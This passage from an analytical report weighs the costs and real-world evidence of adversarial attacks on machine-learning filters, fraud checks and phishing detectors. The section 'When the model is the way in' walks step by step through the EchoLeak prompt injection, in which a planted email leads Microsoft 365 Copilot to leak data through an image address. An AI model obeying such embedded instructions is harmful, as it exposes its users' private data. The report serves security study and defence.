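| Imitate an ordinary customer | $150 | $15,000 |
| Study the model first | −$2,750 | $22,000 |
| Break in and switch off the check | About −$9,980 | −$7,750 |

Studying the model pays off only after 30 orders. If the shop notices the fraud and retrains the model before then, the fraudster would have done better with the simple approach. This is one reason a sophisticated attack may be worthwhile for a large criminal group but not for a single thief.

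Suppose getting a banned picture past a filter is worth $20 to the person posting it. Cropping the picture or adding a border costs $1 of effort and works 30% of the time, so it is worth an average of $5 after costs. A transfer attack prepared on public models costs $5 and works 70% of the time, so it is worth $9. The poster could also try up to three different crude edits, stopping at the first that works. If the results are independent, this succeeds 65.7% of the time at an average cost of $2.19, so it is worth about $10.95, more than the transfer attack.

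The crude approach gets about 1.5 uploads blocked on average, compared with 0.3 for the transfer attack. If each blocked upload costs the poster more than about $1.60, the transfer attack is the better choice. A $10 account that survives five to ten blocked uploads loses $1 to $2 of its value with each one, so either approach could be better. Breaking into the platform to switch off the filter isn't worthwhile for a $20 picture.

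### Do attackers need subtle changes at all?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that attackers rarely need to limit themselves to the tiny changes that most research on defences assumed. They looked for real products and asked how much freedom an attacker would have in each.

| What the input must be like | Example |
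|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a given original | None that they found convincing |
| Changed in any way that keeps the original content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything that looks normal to bystanders | A disguise that fools a camera while guards are watching |
| Anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

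People watching an illegal boxing stream want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a large border. Malware authors can rewrite their whole program, so they have no reason to change only a few features of an existing one.

Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether attackers would bother to fool the model. Researchers had often discussed stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines can cover the number plate with fake mud. If an altered cheque makes a bank's machine read too large an amount, the bank will reverse the payment once an employee sees the cheque, so an ordinary forgery may work better.

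An attacker can sometimes succeed by submitting ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack". If a filter misses 5% of banned pictures, an attacker who doesn't care which picture gets through will need about 20 uploads on average. Defences that make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs make this attack easier.

Researchers tested a leading defence of the time, designed to protect a model that reads handwritten digits from small changes to the image. Changing the background while leaving the digit readable fooled the model every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six queries. Digit readers are much simpler than current commercial models, but crude attacks haven't disappeared. Apruzzese and colleagues found phishers using cropped and blurred logos four years later, and participants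 in the recent agent contests succeeded with ordinary text.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper who had helped develop the Fast Gradient Sign Method, disagreed with his co-authors about what a model's ordinary error rate implies about its security. He pointed out that an attacker cares whether a mistake is easy to find, works repeatedly, and carries over to other models. A fraudster can't build a business on random mistakes, but a method that reliably produces mistakes is worth paying for. He also defended research on small changes to inputs as basic science that might help security later.

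Apruzzese and colleagues criticise the paper for focusing on images and neural networks and for covering only research from before 2018. These limits make its list of examples less reliable, but Apruzzese and colleagues' own evidence from phishing mostly supports the paper's conclusion.

More recent attacks on chatbots are a better counterexample. The seller whose altered watch picture misled shopping assistants needed customers to see a normal watch, and someone spreading a doctored news photograph needs readers to believe it. A subtle change is useful in these cases because the attacker must fool the model without alerting the people who see the picture. The change still doesn't have to be invisible, and some of those alterations were visible.

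For filters, the argument in Gilmer and colleagues' paper largely supports the view that adversarial attacks are a practical threat, though it is sometimes taken to mean that they aren't. A cropped video of a boxing match that gets past a copyright detector is an adversarial example, and it takes very little effort to make. The paper showed that attackers don't need subtle changes in most cases. Only some of its examples, such as knocking over a sign, work without fooling the model.

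### How break-ins begin

Two annual reports describe how attackers get into organisations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The table shows how the break-ins began. Mandiant's figures for stolen credentials and earlier compromises come from SecurityWeek.

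| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access left by an earlier compromise | Not listed | 10% |

Verizon's and Mandiant's categories don't match exactly, and neither list is complete. Verizon's shares exclude mistakes and deliberate misuse by staff. Mandiant's shares cover only investigations that identified how the attackers got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

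Stolen credentials matter more than the table suggests. Their share in Verizon's data fell from 22% the year before, partly because of a new category for live deception. Without that category, the share would have been 16%. Attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of the breaches, often after getting in another way.

The mix of break-in methods also varies by industry. For banks and insurers, Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts software flaws at 22%, phishing at 20% and stolen credentials at 15%.

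Attackers often don't have to discover a software flaw themselves, because many known flaws stay unfixed. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Of the flaws that attackers were trying to use almost every day, 80% had been public since before 2024.

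Break-ins can also pay well. The median ransom payment in Verizon's data was $139,875, and 31% of ransomware victims paid. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of about $43,000 per victim. It is rough because the two figures come from different samples and a few very large payments would raise the average. An attacker would need to get a great many banned pictures past a filter to earn as much.

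### What the breach figures leave out

These reports count only detected incidents. In Mandiant's investigations, the organisation found the first evidence itself 52% of the time, outsiders such as the police or a supplier told it 34% of the time, and the attackers announced themselves 14% of the time (44% for ransomware). The statistics therefore overrepresent criminals who want attention relative to thieves who leave quietly. Verizon may also overcount some incidents, because it collects data from public extortion campaigns and acknowledges that ransomware groups invent victims.

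The percentages also don't measure how often each method fails. If phishing starts 16% of breaches, that could be the result of a few skilful attempts or millions of poor ones, so the 16% can't be used as p in the formula.

The figures also don't show that adversarial attacks are rare, because they exclude most successful evasion. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party obtains data, so it would not count a fraudster who fools a bank's model to get a loan, or someone who evades a filter to post a banned picture.

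### Which is quicker?

Neither report measures how long attackers take to get in, but both give related times. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and passing the access on to others. According to Mandiant, the median time between the first break-in and a second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The specialists often install the second group's software during the first infection, so the second group can get in almost instantly. The 22 seconds excludes the time the specialists spent finding a victim.

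Once inside, attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. The longer median partly reflects how long these attackers wanted to stay, so it doesn't show that they worked slowly.

Evasion can take a few minutes if the attacker already has the software, but developing the attack can take weeks, as the phishing contest showed. An attacker who buys access to a network also avoids most of the preparation, so the fairest comparison is between attackers who both start from nothing or both already have the tools.

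### Insiders can avoid the model altogether

An employee may be able to get the result an attacker wants without fooling the model. Someone who reviews suspicious payments can approve one, and an administrator may be able to add a malicious program to the list of trusted files.

Insiders were involved in 12% of the breaches in Verizon's data, but many of them had made mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong place. Privilege misuse, in which people abuse the access they have, accounted for only about 3% of all breaches. Among the insiders, 75% were ordinary users and 19% were system administrators. Administrators can do more damage, but a fraudster may need help only from a clerk who handles the relevant queue.

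In the fraud example, suppose an employee agrees to approve flagged orders for $10,000, so that 90 of 100 orders go through. Bribery would then be worth $30,000, more than the $22,000 from studying the model. But if there is a 30% chance that the employee refuses and reports the approach, the expected value falls to 0.7 × $30,000 = $21,000, slightly less than studying the model, even before counting the risk of prison.

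Companies can make bribery harder by requiring two people to approve a large payment. They also usually record what each employee does, so they can identify an insider who approves a fraudulent payment. But an outsider whose order passes an automatic check may look like an ordinary customer.

An insider may also help with an adversarial attack by revealing which features a model uses or copying its weights. This could suit an employee who can read the code but can't change decisions, and such help might be harder to notice than approving a payment.

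### When the model is the way in

Indirect prompt injection can give an attacker what a break-in would if the assistant has access to a company's data.

In June 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security disclosed an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a customer's emails and files. They called it EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. It worked roughly as follows:

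1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant, written to look like ordinary text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The instructions tell Copilot to put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the information in it, to the attacker.

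The employee doesn't have to click anything or even open the email. EchoLeak showed that this attack was possible, but Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

Trying an adversarial attack costs about as much as sending an email, and the attacker could gain about as much as from a break-in. Most of the cost is in finding a method that gets past the product's defences. That method may then work against every company that uses the same assistant.

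The supplier of a hosted assistant can also fix a flaw for every customer at once. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything to be protected from EchoLeak. With ordinary software flaws, each organisation usually has to apply the fix itself, and many take more than a month. An injection method against a large hosted assistant could therefore stop working soon after it is discovered, although an attacker who keeps it secret may be able to use it for longer.

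The attack works only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft. To cut off the third, a company could stop the assistant's answers from loading outside images, which doesn't require making the model better at recognising malicious instructions. It would also have to close other routes, such as sending email or filling in web forms.

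Attackers can also target an AI product's connections to other services without misleading the model. Verizon describes a campaign involving Drift, Salesloft's sales chat application. Attackers obtained the digital keys that let Drift use customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records, and used them to take customer data. The method was conventional, but the attackers could reach the data because customers had given Drift access to it.

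Mandiant reports that QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials, checked infected computers for AI command-line tools. If it found one, it gave the tool prepared prompts to search for configuration files. This saved the attackers some work, but they had already got malicious software onto the computer without the AI tool.

These cases weaken the argument that an attacker who can reach an AI system would always do better to break in conventionally. The EchoLeak attack broke in by emailing the assistant. Conventional theft was enough in the Drift case, and a more robust chat model would not have stopped it.

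### Is AI making break-ins cheaper?

AI is helping attackers with conventional break-ins, but the available breach data doesn't show how much cheaper it has made them. For its 2026 report, Verizon studied 793 people or groups that the AI company Anthropic had caught using its models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker asked for help with about 15 techniques, and a few asked about 40 or 50.

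Most of these techniques were well known. Verizon compared them with a public catalogue of malicious software and found a median of 55 programs that already used the same technique. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the attackers as high or critical risk. AI therefore mainly saved attackers time on methods others had already developed, which matters if those attackers previously lacked the skill or patience to use them.

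The data covers only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful ones. It also doesn't cover people who used other companies' models or ran a public model on their own computers.

Of the AI-assisted activity aimed at getting into a network, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved software flaws. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that better-written messages may not have made phishing of organisations more successful. This is plausible but hard to establish from phishing's share alone, because phishing could have become more successful while other methods grew just as fast. Verizon also notes that its data wouldn't capture more successful fraud against individuals.

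CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the growth in attacks through software flaws more to slow patching than to AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* reports that, according to Verizon, AI has in some cases cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from months to hours. Both could be true, since a 43-day delay in patching matters much more if attackers can exploit a flaw within a day.

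The breaches in these reports all happened before the end of 2025, and AI models have become considerably better at finding and exploiting flaws since then. Verizon wrote most of its discussion of this in February 2026 and had to update it within about two months because of new models. Companies can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, but finding them faster will help only if customers can also install the fixes faster.

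AI also makes adversarial attacks cheaper. Engineering is the expensive part, according to Berlin, and AI coding tools can now do much of it. In the fraud example, cutting the preparation cost from $3,000 to $1,500 would make studying the model worthwhile after 15 orders instead of 30. The same tools might halve the $1,000 cost of tricking an employee, raising the value of that break-in from $4,000 to $4,500. A cheaper break-in wouldn't draw the fraudster away from the model unless it was also a better way to get orders approved.

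## Have real attackers used adversarial examples, and would we know?

Criminals have altered inputs to get them past machine-learning models, and researchers have collected thousands of examples. Most of the alterations are simple, such as blurring a logo or adding noise to a picture. It is much less clear whether criminals also calculate adversarial examples with gradients or surrogate models. An altered input rarely shows how it was made, and many companies don't look for such inputs.

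### What phishers did to get past one detector

Apruzzese and colleagues began by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it held over 1,600 reports, of which two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". These numbers are a poor measure of how many attacks occur, because the searches would miss a report that only said someone had tricked a model, and they predate the spread of chatbots.

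The researchers then asked a large security company what its analysts saw. The company's phishing detector examines a screenshot of each web page. Several image classifiers do separate jobs, such as recognising logos or finding login forms, and the system combines their results into a score. Pages with uncertain scores go to human analysts.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. They discarded the other pages they reviewed, which merely differed from the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo. The table shows what the phishers had done.

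| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several forms or images, overlapping or in a grid | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the login wording, as in "Passwrd" | 6 |
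| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used that approach for decades. A hurried customer may still recognise a bank from a blurred logo.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers probably hadn't calculated these changes, because simple tricks worked and the pages looked nothing like the output of a gradient search. The detector also gives outsiders little information. To learn how it classified a phishing page, a phisher has to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page, and wait to see whether it ends up on a blocklist.

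But the researchers couldn't rule out that attackers had used a program to choose their changes. A screenshot of a blurred logo looks the same whether a person guessed how to blur it or a program tried 500 versions and kept the best. They wrote that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

The researchers' method of choosing pages also made calculated attacks harder to find. A fully successful attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never reach an analyst. They also picked out the 100 pages by eye, which favours visible changes. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks with some success, but weak evidence about how many use anything more sophisticated.

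The pages are four years old. In a 2023 talk, Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, two of the researchers still described 11 tactics that phishers used. AI coding tools have since made it easier to automate attacks, so the mix of methods may have changed.

### Skilled attackers may not need gradients

The 2021 phishing contest described in the previous section gave attackers much better conditions than a real phisher has. Each of the seven detectors gave every page a score between 0 and 1, and a page counted as evading a detector if it scored below 0.1. Contestants could submit as many pages as they liked. These conditions suit the score-based attacks that researchers study, but the winners didn't use one.

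The winners, who usually work on machine-learning defences at Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors and attack the copies. They changed their minds when they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries, since copying a model usually takes far more and the rules broke ties by number of queries. Testing all ten pages on all seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winners' total of 320 was enough for fewer than five complete tests.

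Instead, they edited the pages' HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the company's detector analysed this code, not a picture of the page. Someone who knows HTML well can rewrite much of it without changing what a visitor sees.

The top two teams also benefited from submitting late. They made no submissions until day 31 of the 42-day contest, when they already knew how many queries they had to beat. A criminal wouldn't care about the ranking and might prefer the fourth-placed team's automated approach. In a separate contest on malware, Apruzzese and colleagues found that expert knowledge was also enough to fool detectors whose designers had prepared for adversarial attacks.

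The contest makes the phishing study harder to interpret. If experts can beat seven detectors by editing code, phishers whose pages show no signs of gradient-based methods aren't necessarily unskilled. They may have understood the detector well and chosen the easiest method that worked.

### Crimes, demonstrations and doubtful cases

The table includes the phishing study and several other cases that people cite as real attacks. "Calculated" means the attacker chose the changes with an optimisation method, such as a gradient search.

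| Case | Type | Attacker's access | Calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Crime | Could check a blocklist | No sign of it |
| Explicit advertising pictures, 2019 | Crime | Could post pictures | No sign of it |
| Face checks on a Chinese tax system, from 2018 | Crime, but disputed as an adversarial attack | Controlled the phone supplying the video | No sign of it |
| Cylance's malware detector, 2019 | Research demonstration | Had a copy of the product | No, the researchers studied how the product worked |
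| Image errors in self-driving cars, reported in 2022 | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gmail's file sorter, 2025 | Research demonstration | Had the model's weights | Yes |

Explicit advertising pictures are the clearest case of criminals using adversarial examples on a large scale. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied more than 4,000 of these pictures, which underground advertisers had altered to get past content filters. The advertisers added noise and transparent boxes, among other changes, but the pictures still had to attract customers and carry the advertisement.

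In their slides, Yuan and colleagues contrast these pictures with the adversarial examples researchers usually study, whose changes are almost invisible. The advertisers' changes were easy to see, and anyone with ordinary image-editing software could make similar ones. One picture led to the advertised site through a link shortener run by Sina and a redirect at SoHu, both large Chinese internet companies. This presumably helped hide the destination, so the advertisers may have had to get past more than the image filter. Filters have changed a great deal since 2019, but the 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues show that altered pictures can still get past commercial ones.

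The tax case is in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Two people in China bought photographs of other people's faces and turned them into videos. They used modified phones to send the videos to the tax system's face check in place of a live camera feed. They then issued invoices through a shell company and collected about $77 million.

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) cites a face-recognition fraud, apparently this one, as evidence that criminals carry out adversarial attacks. Whether the fraud counts as one depends on which part of the system failed. The video showed the victim's face, so a model that matched it to the victim's photograph gave the right answer. The system's mistake was accepting that a live person was in front of the camera. If a model made that decision, the video was an adversarial example for that model. If ordinary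 software accepted the phone's camera feed without checking it, the fraud had little to do with machine learning.

In the Cylance case, researchers at Skylight Cyber found that the company's product treated files from a popular video game favourably. They added text from the game to malicious programs, and Cylance's model then rated many of these programs as safe, although they still worked. The researchers needed a copy of the product and considerable skill, but they did not need gradients. A criminal with a licence could have looked for the same weakness.

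The Gmail attack did use gradients, but it was a research demonstration, as was EchoLeak, the prompt injection against Copilot. Both show that criminals could have carried out such attacks, but neither is evidence that any did.

### What practitioners say has happened to them

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who worked with AI whether anyone had ever got around one of their AI systems, and 24 said yes.

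| Description | Number |
|---|---|
| Too vague to classify | 9 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data at a partner company delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

The evasion cases are less convincing. One respondent wrote that job seekers were sending a system large numbers of entries to improve their search strategy. The other two described self-driving cars that misread images, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. At most one of the 139 respondents therefore described deliberate evasion.

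However, another respondent had seen users post different comments to find out what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then share the results so that others could avoid detection. This is a simple black-box attack. The respondent mentioned it only when explaining an answer about membership inference, so people may see evasion without thinking of it as an attack. Practitioners interviewed for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* often confused threats to machine learning with other security threats, which supports this explanation.

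The larger survey that Grosse and colleagues ran in 2023 also asked people how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers were spread around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use. The respondents may have had no idea, or the question may have been a bad one.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that attacks may seem rare partly because few models are exposed to them. This is plausible for white-box evasion but less so for black-box evasion, because about a third of the models in the survey met the conditions for it.

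Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for a 2020 paper. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the organisations didn't have a clear idea of what an attack on their models would look like. Kumar and colleagues called for a shared catalogue of attacks. MITRE's catalogue now partly meets that need, but companies can only contribute the attacks they notice.

IBM's more recent breach figures, described earlier, don't say how many of the incidents involving AI models were evasion.

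### Why an attack could go unnoticed

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. None said they monitored their models for adversarial attacks. Nearly half hadn't heard of such attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

Some practitioners watched their models' accuracy or waited for customers to complain. Mink and colleagues point out that these methods may reveal poisoning that makes a model much worse, or an attacker who sends very many queries. They would probably miss evasion that affects only a few inputs. If a fraud model handles a million payments and an attacker gets 50 past it, the model's accuracy falls by 0.005 percentage points.

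One participant offered customers a model through a public interface but thought an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples. This is the confusion about "access" described in the first section. Someone who thinks an attack requires a break-in has little reason to examine ordinary customers' inputs.

A participant who worked for a defence contractor had a very different view of adversarial attacks and said, "we see it all the time." This person's team had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. The team may have faced more attacks than the others, or been better at noticing them. The participant didn't describe the attacks, so some may not have been evasion attacks.

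These 21 people aren't a representative sample, and the interviews are at least three years old. Large AI suppliers now watch for some kinds of misuse, as Anthropic did when it caught the attackers described in Verizon's study. But looking for customers who want help with hacking won't necessarily reveal a picture that makes a supplier's model misread a face.

### Are attacks rare, or do people miss them?

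One explanation for the short list of cases is that attackers seldom need calculated adversarial examples, because simpler methods usually cost less. Another is that the attacks happen but companies miss them, misunderstand them or keep quiet about them. The number of recorded cases is roughly

R = N × a × b × c,

where N is the number of attacks, a is the share that someone notices, b is the share of those that someone recognises as attacks on a model, and c is the share of recognised attacks that become public.

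If there were 10 attacks, and people noticed half, recognised half of those as attacks and made 40% of those public, there would be one recorded case. There would also be one if there were 1,000 attacks, but people noticed 10%, recognised 20% of those and made 5% of those public. We can't tell from a short list of cases whether attacks are rare or common unless someone measures these three percentages.

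For phishing, the first explanation has better support. Analysts found many simple tricks, and phishers have little reason to replace methods that work. Some of the pages that the detector accepted with high confidence could still have been calculated attacks.

There is much less evidence about attacks on fraud checks and companies' internal models. A bank may learn that a loan was fraudulent when the borrower disappears, but it may never find out whether the borrower had worked out what the model missed or was just lucky. If nobody examines the application again, the bank will record an attack on the model as an ordinary bad loan.

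Both explanations can be true at once. The users who tested a spam filter by trial and error used a simple method, and their employer's account of it became public only through an anonymous survey.

### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful inputs to study are ones that a model confidently accepted and someone later found to be harmful. Phishing victims report some web pages of this kind. If those pages mostly used blurred logos and similar tricks, that would be much stronger evidence that calculated attacks are rare than a study of pages the model was unsure about can provide. Banks could likewise study approved payments that turned out to be fraudulent.

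Companies can plant test attacks to measure what share of attacks they notice. Suppose testers secretly submit 50 altered inputs and the security team finds five. If the team also finds two real attacks in that period, the true number of real attacks is probably closer to 20 than to two. The estimate is very rough with such small numbers, and it's misleading if the planted attacks are easier or harder to notice than the real ones.

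Investigators could also look for signs that the inputs were calculated. A platform could run stored pictures through public CLIP encoders, which researchers have used as surrogates, and examine the ones where the result doesn't match what people see. This would produce false alarms, and it could miss pictures prepared on other models. Apruzzese and colleagues mention early research on tracing attacks after the fact, but in 2022 they considered it extremely difficult to distinguish a calculated example from a good guess.

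Query records could reveal attackers who practised on the target, but not those who used only a surrogate model. A person making small edits by hand might also produce records that look like a short automated search. Software on computers that police seize from fraudsters would be better evidence, because it could show how the attacker chose the changes.

Finally, companies could watch what attackers do once the simple tricks are blocked. Suppose a phishing detector is trained to recognize blurred and stretched logos. If phishers switch to other crude edits, they probably still have easy options. If they start using calculated examples, they probably hadn't needed them while the simple tricks worked. The company would need to keep checking pages that its detector confidently accepts, or it could mistake a move to better attacks for a fall in phishing.
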